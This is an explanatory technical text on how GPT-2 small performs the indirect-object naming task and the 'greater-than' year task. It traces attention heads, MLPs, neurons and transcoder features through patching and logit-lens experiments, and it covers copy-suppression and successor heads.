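Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign reversed, their copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. These negative name movers make the right answer less likely, which is an odd result of training. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads help GPT-2 hedge, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, but did not test this.

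### The heads that steer the name movers

A head's attention depends on its query, here at position 14, and on the keys at the positions it might attend to. Wang and colleagues set the keys aside because " Mary" comes so early that its vector probably holds little about the task. They then used path patching and found four heads that affect the name movers' queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first " John" and less to " Mary".

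These heads therefore normally reduce the name movers' attention to " John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink. They act at position 14 and put an average of 51% of their attention on the second " John".

Later work supports the idea that these heads control the choice. *The price of knowing how a network computes* found that three of the four are enough to switch GPT-2's answer to the other name, but no single head or pair of heads anywhere in the model is.

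### The word or its position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word " John" or away from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they ran GPT-2 on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from another prompt. The table shows the results, with names changed to match the running example. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

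| Names in the prompt that supplied the outputs | Place to avoid | Word to avoid | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | second name | John | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | second name | Bob | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | second name | Mary | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | first name | John | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | first name | Alice | −1.96 | −2.31 |
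| Mary and John … Mary | first name | Mary | −3.16 | −3.30 |

In the second row, the heads no longer carry any useful information about the word, but GPT-2 still clearly prefers " Mary". In the fourth row they carry the right word and the wrong place, and GPT-2 switches to " John". Both signals matter, and position matters more. Wang and colleagues summarised the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

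where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reverse, and S_tok is 1 for the original word, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. The average error is about 7% of the original difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its model of this task on the same two signals.

The formula's values are too low in all six rows, and adding a constant of about 0.28 would improve the fit. A small part of the preference for " Mary" may therefore reach the output without passing through these four heads. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues removed all four heads from their circuit, and a difference of 0.24 remained.

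### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to position 10, but the position signal is about position 4, so other heads must already have brought that information to position 10. To find them, Wang and colleagues patched paths from heads at position 10 into the values that the S-inhibition heads read there, and four heads had clearly larger effects than the rest.

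Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second " John" back to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to " went", the token after the first " John". They behave as induction heads, which, given a sequence A B … A, attend to B and make B more likely to come next. An induction head can find B only if the vector there records that A came just before. Patching the keys of the induction heads at " went" identified 2.2 and 4.11, the previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token immediately before.

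To test whether the heads play these roles outside the task, Wang and colleagues fed GPT-2 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after the earlier copy. So the roles don't depend on names or the sentence templates.

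The circuit also includes three heads that have less distinct attention patterns and mainly affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, though it did not behave like one at all on random tokens. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads.

Wang and colleagues then tested the effects of word and position separately again, this time by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads had caused. Using outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop.

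These heads therefore supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The token signal most likely comes from the vector at position 10, which has contained the word " John" since the embedding and which the S-inhibition heads read directly.

### What "position" means

Wang and colleagues did not establish what the position signal encodes. When they replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from prompts with longer introductions, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal does not encode the name's absolute position. They expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences of " John".

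Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large list. They applied one to the attention output of layer 5, which contains three of the induction heads, and removed the features one by one. Three features clearly mattered, and all three were active on a repeated word that had earlier appeared next to "and". This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

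They tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second " John". One set of replacements came from prompts with different names and with extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the name's place relative to "and" stayed the same. These replacements preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. Another set, from prompts that were identical except that "alongside" replaced "and", preserved only 43%.

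This is strong evidence against distance, because the extra text changed the distance but did little harm. It is weaker evidence for Kissane and colleagues' proposal that "and" accounts for the whole signal. The 43% that survived could reflect another cue to the order of the names, or it could be an effect of the baseline, since zeroing removes constants as well as the signal. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so their prompts could not distinguish "the name after 'and'" from "the second name".

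### The sentence run forwards

With the groups in place, one can follow the example through the layers:

1. In layers 0 and 3, the duplicate-token heads at position 10 attend to the first " John" and write that the name has occurred before, along with information about where.
2. In layers 2 and 4, the previous-token heads at " went" attend to the token before it and write that this token was " John".
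3. In layers 5 and 6, the induction heads at position 10 match the second " John" with that record and attend to " went". Their output adds to the position signal, which in this sentence means that the repeated name came after "and".
4. In layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads at " to" attend to the second " John" and copy the position signal and the word " John" to position 14.
5. In layers 9 and 10, the name movers compute their queries from the vector at position 14, which now contains both signals. The match with the first " John" is poor, so they attend mostly to " Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.
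6. In layers 10 and 11, the negative name movers reduce the lead of " Mary" somewhat, but not enough to change the answer.

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as finding the names, removing any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. The circuit reaches the same result less directly, because none of its heads moves " Mary" to position 14 until layer 9. The earlier heads only pass on which name to avoid, mostly as a pointer to its location. No part of the circuit identifies who gives and who receives, so its choice of name depends on repetition rather than grammar.

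All the information the S-inhibition heads use has to pass through the second " John", and a different method has since confirmed that this position matters. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identified a small set of directions there that carries the answer. Removing them reduced GPT-2's ability to separate the two names to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a similar set at the last token reduced it only to 0.83.

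### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The circuit contains no MLPs. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first seemed essential. Without it, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one. Removing the other eleven together had much the same effect, with a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs may do something essential together, or removing eleven at once may damage the model too much for it to work well on any task. The experiment doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues also did not study the effect of layer normalisation.

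Later work suggests that some MLPs help the name movers recognise names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced one prompt as the representative of a group of similar prompts. The right answer to this prompt was "Justin". Five MLPs (0, 1, 2, 7 and 8) and head 0.8 marked "Justin" as a proper noun, which made heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it more. The marking affects the name's key, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their analysis.

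*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found a role for the keys. It found different circuits for prompts beginning "When Mary and John" and prompts beginning "When John and Mary". In one circuit, the name movers attend to the answer through a feature in its key that marks consecutive entities. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, which would have hidden this difference.

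Wang and colleagues also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second " John". They looked for heads that influence these heads' queries and found none with a significant direct effect.

An ordinary induction head at the second " John" would make " went" more likely, because " went" followed the first " John". In this circuit, the induction heads' output works as a position signal instead. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. Kissane and colleagues showed what the signal contains, but not how the weights of heads 5.5 and 6.9 produce it.

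### Pieces smaller than a head

Several later studies break heads down into smaller parts using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces. The query-key matrix of a GPT-2 head, for example, is a sum of 64 terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

The attention score between positions i and j (leaving out constants called biases) is then the sum of

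σₖ · (xᵢ · uₖ) · (vₖ · xⱼ)

over all k. Each term checks for one direction in the vector at position i and one in the vector at position j. The output-value matrix splits in the same way, but there each term reads one direction and writes another.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this to study how the S-inhibition heads affect name mover 9.9. They measured how strongly one head's weights write into the directions another head reads. The measure was mostly noise for whole matrices, but when they applied it to single terms, one term in each S-inhibition head stood out. In head 8.6, that term scored five standard deviations above the average term.

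Deleting the strongest term from one head typically reduced 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, though the effect was small for 7.3. Merullo and colleagues then replaced the whole output of 8.10 with a vector along the direction that its strongest term writes. Depending on the vector's sign, 9.9 attended less to either the first name or the second. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, so this direction must signal position regardless of which names appear.

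*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) used the same task to show that patching a chosen direction can change the output for reasons unrelated to what the direction normally does, so experiments of this kind can mislead. Merullo and colleagues therefore compared their directions with results from that earlier work. Patching their directions between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the answer in 35% of cases, compared with 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the purpose. Their directions came close without that optimisation, which makes it more likely that GPT-2 uses them. Merullo and colleagues did not find a comparably simple channel between the previous-token and induction heads.

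Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the decomposition to attention scores. When S-inhibition head 8.6 attends strongly to a token, about six of its 64 terms regularly account for most of the score. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly needs one term, while duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole words.

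Franco and Crovella then looked for earlier heads that write along the relevant directions. They found head 2.8, which is not in the original circuit. It attends to the verb ("gave" in the example) and feeds into 8.6, so the verb may help determine where 8.6 attends. The trace does not show what information 2.8 passes on. It also agrees only partly with the original circuit. After they kept only the most frequent connections, the trace included 69% of the published heads, and about half of the heads it included were published ones.

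Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed every head and MLP in GPT-2 and tested how many of the terms the task needs. They gave each term a learned weight mₖ between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to minimise

KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ · Σₖ mₖ

The second part rewards turning terms down. In the output-value and MLP matrices, a term that the mask turns down receives its input from a contrast prompt instead. With about 9% of the terms still active, accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model, and the KL divergence was 0.21. A small fraction of the terms is therefore enough to reproduce much of the behaviour, though performance is noticeably worse.

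Ahmad and colleagues also tried to interpret individual terms in the query-key matrices of the name movers. In head 9.6, term 7 gives names positive scores (3.5 on average) and action words such as "went" negative ones (−4.4). Term 28 also favours names, often more strongly at their first mention. Term 1 picks out the first token of any text, which GPT-2's heads usually attend to when they have no information to move.

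These terms help to explain how a name mover finds names, but not how it chooses between them. In head 9.9, term 16 gives a repeated name a score about 2.3 lower than the same name's first mention, which Ahmad and colleagues link to S-inhibition. That would help to rule out the " John" at position 10. The harder part is choosing between " Mary" at position 2 and " John" at position 4, which are both first mentions. Term 20 in head 10.0 comes closer to explaining this choice, but it favours the right name in only 54–59% of cases, where chance would give about 50%.

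The evidence that these terms cause GPT-2's choice is also limited. Ahmad and colleagues changed predictions by intervening on individual terms, but in a different task, where GPT-2 chooses between "he" and "she". For the name movers, they based their interpretations on the learned weights and on which words score highly, and they acknowledge that this does not establish what each term contributes to the output.

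## A second worked example: how GPT-2 picks a later year

The indirect-object circuit copies a name that is already in the prompt, and its description leaves out the MLPs. Copying isn't enough to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", because the next two digits should be greater than 32 and the prompt contains no later year to copy them from. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 produces these digits and found that it relies mainly on MLPs.

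### Measuring the behaviour

All the main prompts follow this template, with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2's tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but common years such as 1700 are single tokens, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs when ordinary text is tokenised. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded single-token start years. They also dropped the first and last remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

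Because many answers are right, a logit difference between two tokens would not suit this task. Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and p(y) the probability of the two-digit answer y. The two measures are

probability difference = Σ(y > YY) p(y) − Σ(y ≤ YY) p(y)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both measures run from −1 to 1. For 1732, the first adds the probabilities of 33 to 99 and subtracts those of 00 to 32, while the second subtracts the probability of 31 from that of 33. The second is needed because a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score on the first without using the start year.

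Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 averaged a probability difference of 81.7%, which leaves at most about 9% of the probability on wrong years. Its most probable answer was right every time. The average cutoff sharpness was low, at 6.0%, because GPT-2 spreads most of its probability over the 15 to 20 years after the start year, so each gets only a few per cent.

Probabilities fall again after those 15 to 20 years. Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. Without the training text, nobody can check this. Larger models also do the task well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about one billion parameters, and each ranked a later year first on 99.6% of prompts.

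### Bringing the start year forward

The contrast prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". When a part that normally raises the years after 32 receives this input, it raises the years after 01, including many that are wrong for 1732.

Both prompts call for a later year, so these experiments can't detect any part of GPT-2 that infers this from the wording. The resulting circuit can explain how GPT-2 uses the start year, but not how it infers that the answer should be later.

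Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effect. The MLPs need attention heads to bring "32" forward to the final "17". The search found six heads that feed MLP 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11), while 9.1 feeds MLP 9. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists an eighth head, 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues discuss only for a different kind of prompt.

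The heads attend from the last position to "32". Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. This fits their attention to "32", which followed the earlier "17".

### Reading a part's output as words

To find out what each part writes, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes a vector from inside the model and converts it to logits as if it were the final vector. It is often used on the residual stream, to see what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Hanna and colleagues applied it to the output c of a single head or MLP:

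score of token t = c · u(t)

where u(t) is the learned vector that GPT-2 uses to score t. For each part, they plotted the scores in a grid, with start years down the side and possible answers across the top.

The bright diagonal in the heads' grids shows that the heads raise the start year itself. On a 1732 prompt, they raise "32" more than any other token in the vocabulary. This would be wrong as a direct contribution to the answer, which must be later than 32, so Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which turn it into a preference for later years.

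The MLPs differ in their grids and in the routes by which they affect the answer. The table shows how much performance fell when one MLP's contribution along each route was replaced with its contribution from the 01 prompt.

| Part | What its output raises | Fall, direct route to the logits | Fall, routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Mainly the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
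| MLP 10 | Years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the 50 years after it | Its only route | None |

MLP 8 therefore mostly prepares information for the later MLPs. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 appear to do the comparison together, each adding to the result of the one before.

The logit lens can mislead. It assumes that vectors inside the model use the same directions as the output vocabulary, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls its main limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for two other models, BLOOM and GPT Neo. The lens also skips the final layer normalisation. Hanna and colleagues checked their grids by patching each part's direct route to the logits and recording how the years' scores changed. This gave the same patterns, differing only in size. The result supports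 using the lens to measure direct effects on the answer, but it doesn't show which directions the MLPs read from the heads' output.

### Inside MLP 10

Patching most of MLP 10's neurons individually made almost no difference. For those that mattered, the logit lens gives a simple formula. Neuron k contributes

aₖ(YY) · (wₖ · u(y))

to the score of answer y, where aₖ(YY) is its activation for that start year and wₖ is its fixed vector of output weights. The start year affects only the first factor. It can make the neuron's effect stronger or weaker, but it can't change which years the neuron favours relative to others. A comparison has to move the boundary as the start year changes, so no single neuron can perform one.

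Several neurons added together can compare a candidate year with the start year. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all years after 40 and is active when the start year is near 40, while another raises the scores of years after 60 and is active when the start year is near 60. Together they put the boundary between earlier and later years in roughly the right place for both start years. Some of the real neurons don't fit this pattern. Of the ten most important, one raises the scores of late years whatever the start year, and another lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in about the last ten of the century. The sum of these ten neurons gives a rough version of the comparison, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gives a more precise one.

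This doesn't explain how the neurons become active for the right start years. Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering the MLPs, when reduced to two dimensions, lie along a curve in the order of their start years. Most of this order is already present in the token embeddings. But removing those dimensions barely affected performance. When they removed all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The order correlates with the start year, but these experiments don't show that GPT-2 relies on it. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive account of how the MLPs compare the years.

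### Testing the circuit

Hanna and colleagues next gave the original prompt to the routes in their circuit and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they swapped the two prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

The score is negative because GPT-2 should favour the years soon after 01 when the circuit's input is 01, and most of these are too early to be correct for a typical start year. This is good evidence that the start year affects the answer mainly through this circuit.

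The circuit begins at the heads, which depend on information from the position of "32". Tracing their inputs back led to MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at that position. When the circuit also specified these earlier routes, the score was still 71.5%. The heads' queries were computed from the original prompt throughout, so this version does not explain how the heads find the start year.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) later reported stricter tests of the circuit. It does not match the full model closely enough to count as equivalent, and some information about the task survives outside it. The researchers could also remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful. The circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so Hanna and colleagues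 had found connections that matter for the task.

Scores for this circuit also depend heavily on what replaces the missing activations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a 235-connection version and swapped some of its connections to make rivals of the same size. They compared the rivals in pairs to see whether the circuit whose output was closer to GPT-2's was also better at giving a later year on new prompts. When the replacements came from other prompts, the closer circuit did worse in 4.4% of pairs. When the replacements were zeros, it did worse in 53.4% of pairs, so the faithfulness score was no better than chance at picking the better circuit.

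### Other prompts, right and wrong

Hanna and colleagues then tried prompts with different wording. The last column shows how much of GPT-2's performance the original circuit recovered by itself. GPT-2 answers the last three prompts incorrectly.

| Prompt, with 32 as the example | GPT-2's continuation | Recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | A later year | 98.8% |
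| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | A higher price | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | A larger number | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | A later year | Over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | A larger number | Over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | 32 | GPT-2 uses other parts |

*Beyond Patching* (2026) supports the price result. It compared the parts that GPT-2 uses for 12 tasks and found that the year and price versions form a single group. For the list of numbers, adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised recovery to 90.3%.

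GPT-2 uses the same circuit on some prompts where it gives the wrong answer. If a war "ended in" 1732, it must have started earlier, and years BC count down, but GPT-2 makes larger numbers more likely in both cases. It also tends to continue short lists of random years with a larger number. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a right answer, GPT-2 doesn't use it. So whatever activates the circuit responds to something cruder than the meaning of the sentence, and the 01 prompts were not designed to identify what that is.

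Hanna and colleagues place this behaviour between memorisation and generalisation. GPT-2 could not handle related tasks such as "less than", and they could not show that it relies on the ordering of its number vectors. Both facts count against a general ability to compare numbers. The circuit might work as a lookup table, in which the heads supply the start year and the MLPs make the years stored as later more likely. Even so, GPT-2 would have to pick out the relevant number and apply the table to prices and lists as well as wars, which goes beyond repeating memorised sentences. Outputs alone can't show whether GPT-2 uses a table or a rule, because a table covering all 100 two-digit numbers would give the same answers as the rule.

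### The same behaviour in learned features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the task with a different unit of explanation, the learned feature. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates GPT-2's MLPs using 589,824 features, few of them active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The method comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, which studies a "replacement model" with a transcoder in place of the MLPs. Goodfire's transcoder is a rough imitation, with 59% token accuracy. For the analysis, Goodfire added the transcoder's errors back in, which restores the original MLP outputs.

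Goodfire selected features using one prompt, about a war that began in 1711. It took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most probable answers, then varied the start year and plotted the same kind of grid as Hanna and colleagues did.

Goodfire's findings broadly agree with those of Hanna and colleagues. Influence runs from the position of "11" to the last position, is concentrated in the later layers, and comes mostly from features that promote larger numbers. In ordinary text, one of these features is active just before the largest number in a series, including in prices and percentages. Hanna and colleagues had not looked for this kind of evidence, and Goodfire found the features without repeating their long series of patching experiments.

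The grids for individual features look less like a comparison. The top feature for the answer "18" raises the scores of years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Goodfire contrasts this with the neurons, which it says show clear greater-than behaviour. But Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron makes the comparison. Each neuron or feature contributes an activation multiplied by a fixed set of scores, so only a sum of them could reproduce the grid of a whole MLP.

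Other differences are harder to explain away. One feature affects the answer only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Some features follow patterns that Hanna and colleagues did not report, such as making even numbers more likely after odd start years or making multiples of five more likely. The feature for even numbers is also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

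The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, which would suggest memorisation, but Goodfire chose them using a single start year and expects other prompts to turn up similar features for other ranges. The transcoder itself may also make the computation look more like a lookup table than it is. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network built to compute its answer in two steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly using only first-layer features, which worked as a lookup table and skipped the intermediate step. Training encourages this because it penalises activating a new feature in a later layer more than having an already active feature write to more layers. In a similar transcoder for GPT-2, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders that wrote only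 to their own layer showed no such imbalance. This is only indirect evidence of the same problem in GPT-2, since nobody knows the model's true features.

The same problem affects the comparison with Hanna and colleagues' circuit. Goodfire's top feature for "18" is in layer 8, but path patching showed that MLP 8 acts mostly through later MLPs. Both can be true, because Goodfire's grid adds together everything the feature writes from layer 8 onwards. The features are easier to describe than a whole MLP, and their activity in other texts gives clues to what they represent. However, the grid doesn't show the order of the steps from MLP 8 to MLP 11.

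Work on newer models raises a further doubt about how much features add to an account based on neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders that imitate one layer at a time in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, around half of the feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The other features were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. If GPT-2's transcoders behave the same way, the most reproducible features would largely match neurons that Hanna and colleagues could have examined directly.

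## Saying what a head, a neuron or a feature does

A head's role in one task may not be its role in general. Head 5.5 helps signal the position of a repeated name in the name circuit, but carries information about the start year to later positions in the later-year circuit. Prompts about Mary and John can't show what such a head does in other English text. To give a part a general label, a researcher has to say which inputs it responds to, what it does to the output, and how much of its total effect on ordinary text the description covers, though few labels come with a figure for this coverage.

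### Word pairs, skip-trigrams and induction

The simplest pattern is the word pair. A model with no layers has only the direct path from embedding to output, so it must predict the next token from the current one alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best approximate the log probability of each token given the one before it. In a deeper model, the heads and MLPs also learn word pairs, and the direct path covers the word-pair statistics that they don't.

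GPT-2 has a further complication, because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. If e(a) is the vector for token a, then, leaving aside layer normalisation and position vectors, the direct path adds

e(a) · e(b)

to the score of b after a. A dot product is the same in either order, so this path raises " Obama" after " Barack" exactly as much as " Barack" after " Obama". GPT-2 needs at least one layer to get the order right. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, gives figures that fit this. He applied the logit lens to about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the top prediction was right 0.7% of the time straight after the embedding, 3.0% after layer 0 and 39.0% at the end. The completion of "Abraham" with "Lincoln" was in place after layer 0. Researchers who read GPT-2's weights therefore often treat the output of the first MLP, not the embedding, as the vector that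 stands for a token.

A single attention head can carry a pattern of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. An earlier source token a and the current token b together change the score of a next token c:

change in score of c = (attention from b to a) × (effect of a on c)

In one-layer models without MLPs, some heads help complete names that the tokeniser splits when no space comes before them. If " Ralph" has already occurred and the current token is "R", these heads attend to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph" as the next token. Another example links "Israel", much earlier in the text, to "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Even in these models, the table of skip-trigrams (source token, current token, next token) doesn't determine the prediction by itself, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the source tokens. " Ralph"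 has less effect if the text also contains a token that draws more of the head's attention.

Most heads in these small models copy, meaning they raise the score of whatever token they attend to. To check this without reading billions of table entries, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the scores. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. Ten of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads by this measure. Elhage and colleagues don't treat the measure as proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

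Induction heads also copy, but they copy the token that followed the current token earlier in the text. When GPT-2 has to predict what follows "The purple ladder fell, so Ann moved the purple", an induction head copies " ladder" because it followed the first " purple".

1. At " ladder" (position 3), a previous-token head attends to position 2 and adds a record that the token before was " purple".
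2. At the second " purple" (position 10), an induction head forms a query from the current token.
3. The key at position 3 contains the record of " purple", so the query matches it better than it matches the key at position 2, where " purple" itself stands.
4. The head attends to position 3 and copies " ladder", which raises its score as the next token.

Induction doesn't need a weight that links purple things with ladders. It works for any pair of tokens A and B, whereas a word-pair table or a skip-trigram head could make this prediction only if training had stored the connection. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that the statistics of English couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this explanation. For every induction head, the matrix that matches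 queries to shifted keys and the matrix that copies both had strongly positive eigenvalues.

Wang and colleagues' random-token test, described earlier, gives similar behavioural evidence for heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2. It shows what the heads can do on repeated text, but not how much of their effect on ordinary text is induction. In the name circuit, their output indicates a position rather than promoting a particular next token. GPT-2 also has more induction heads than the task seems to need. Partly to find out why, Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to inspect all 144 heads. They sorted the features they found into families that respond to distant context, nearby context and repeated sequences.

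### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) set out to describe everything that head 10.7 does. In the name circuit, it is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right answer. They propose that earlier layers often predict a token simply because it has already appeared, and that 10.7 corrects for this. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 predict a second " love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first " love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for " war".

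The first analysis used ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. The sample came from the 5% of tokens where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, three things held at once: the logit lens showed an earlier word already among the top ten predictions, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

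The head's weights support the same conclusion. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's score more than others, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary the token was among the ten whose scores fell most. The head's query should match the key of a token that GPT-2 is currently predicting, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the best-matching key was the predicted token's own. A head that merely attended to copies of the current token might also pass this second test, because GPT-2 embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the current token's vector in place of the predicted token's, and the match was much worse.

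None of this shows how much of the head's work the description covers, so they devised an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. The head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. The ablation makes two changes to this sum:

- It keeps the vectors only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next, and replaces the others with averages.
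- From each vector it keeps only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

They then compared GPT-2's predictions under this ablation with its predictions when the head's direct effect is averaged away completely:

effect explained = 1 − KL(GPT-2, stripped-down head) / KL(GPT-2, no head)

Both divergences are averages over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9%, so the discarded parts of the head account for less than a quarter of the effect of removing it. Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%. On the 1% of tokens where removing the head mattered most, the figure rose to 88.1%.

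This is some of the best evidence for any description of what a part of GPT-2 does. But the 76.9% figure doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour a person could predict from the description, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. The formula also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, though that effect accounts for most of the head's benefit.

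The description explains why head 10.7 works against the correct answer in the name circuit. By layer 10, the name movers in layer 9 have already raised the prediction of " Mary", which appears in the prompt, and 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other prediction of a repeated word. This makes GPT-2 slightly worse on the Mary and John sentence but improves its predictions overall. The suppression also helps to explain why removing the name movers does so little damage, because without their prediction the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the removal to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

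### Heads that count up

Other heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2 models. To score a head, they pass a token through the embedding, the first MLP, the head's output-value matrix and the output matrix. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" then scores higher than all the other days. They repeat this for numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviations and letters, and call any head that succeeds on more than half of the tokens a successor head.

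The clearest successor head in GPT-2 small is 9.1, which is also part of the later-year circuit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that it has a successor score of 87% on numerals and 91% on number words, against averages of about 3% for all heads. It also has a copy score of 59% on numerals. The two numeral scores add up to more than 100%, so this version of the test must count more than the single highest-scoring token. The head evidently raises the scores of both the number it attends to and the next one. This fits the later-year circuit, where the heads raise the score of the start year itself, although the name "successor head" suggests an effect only on the next number.

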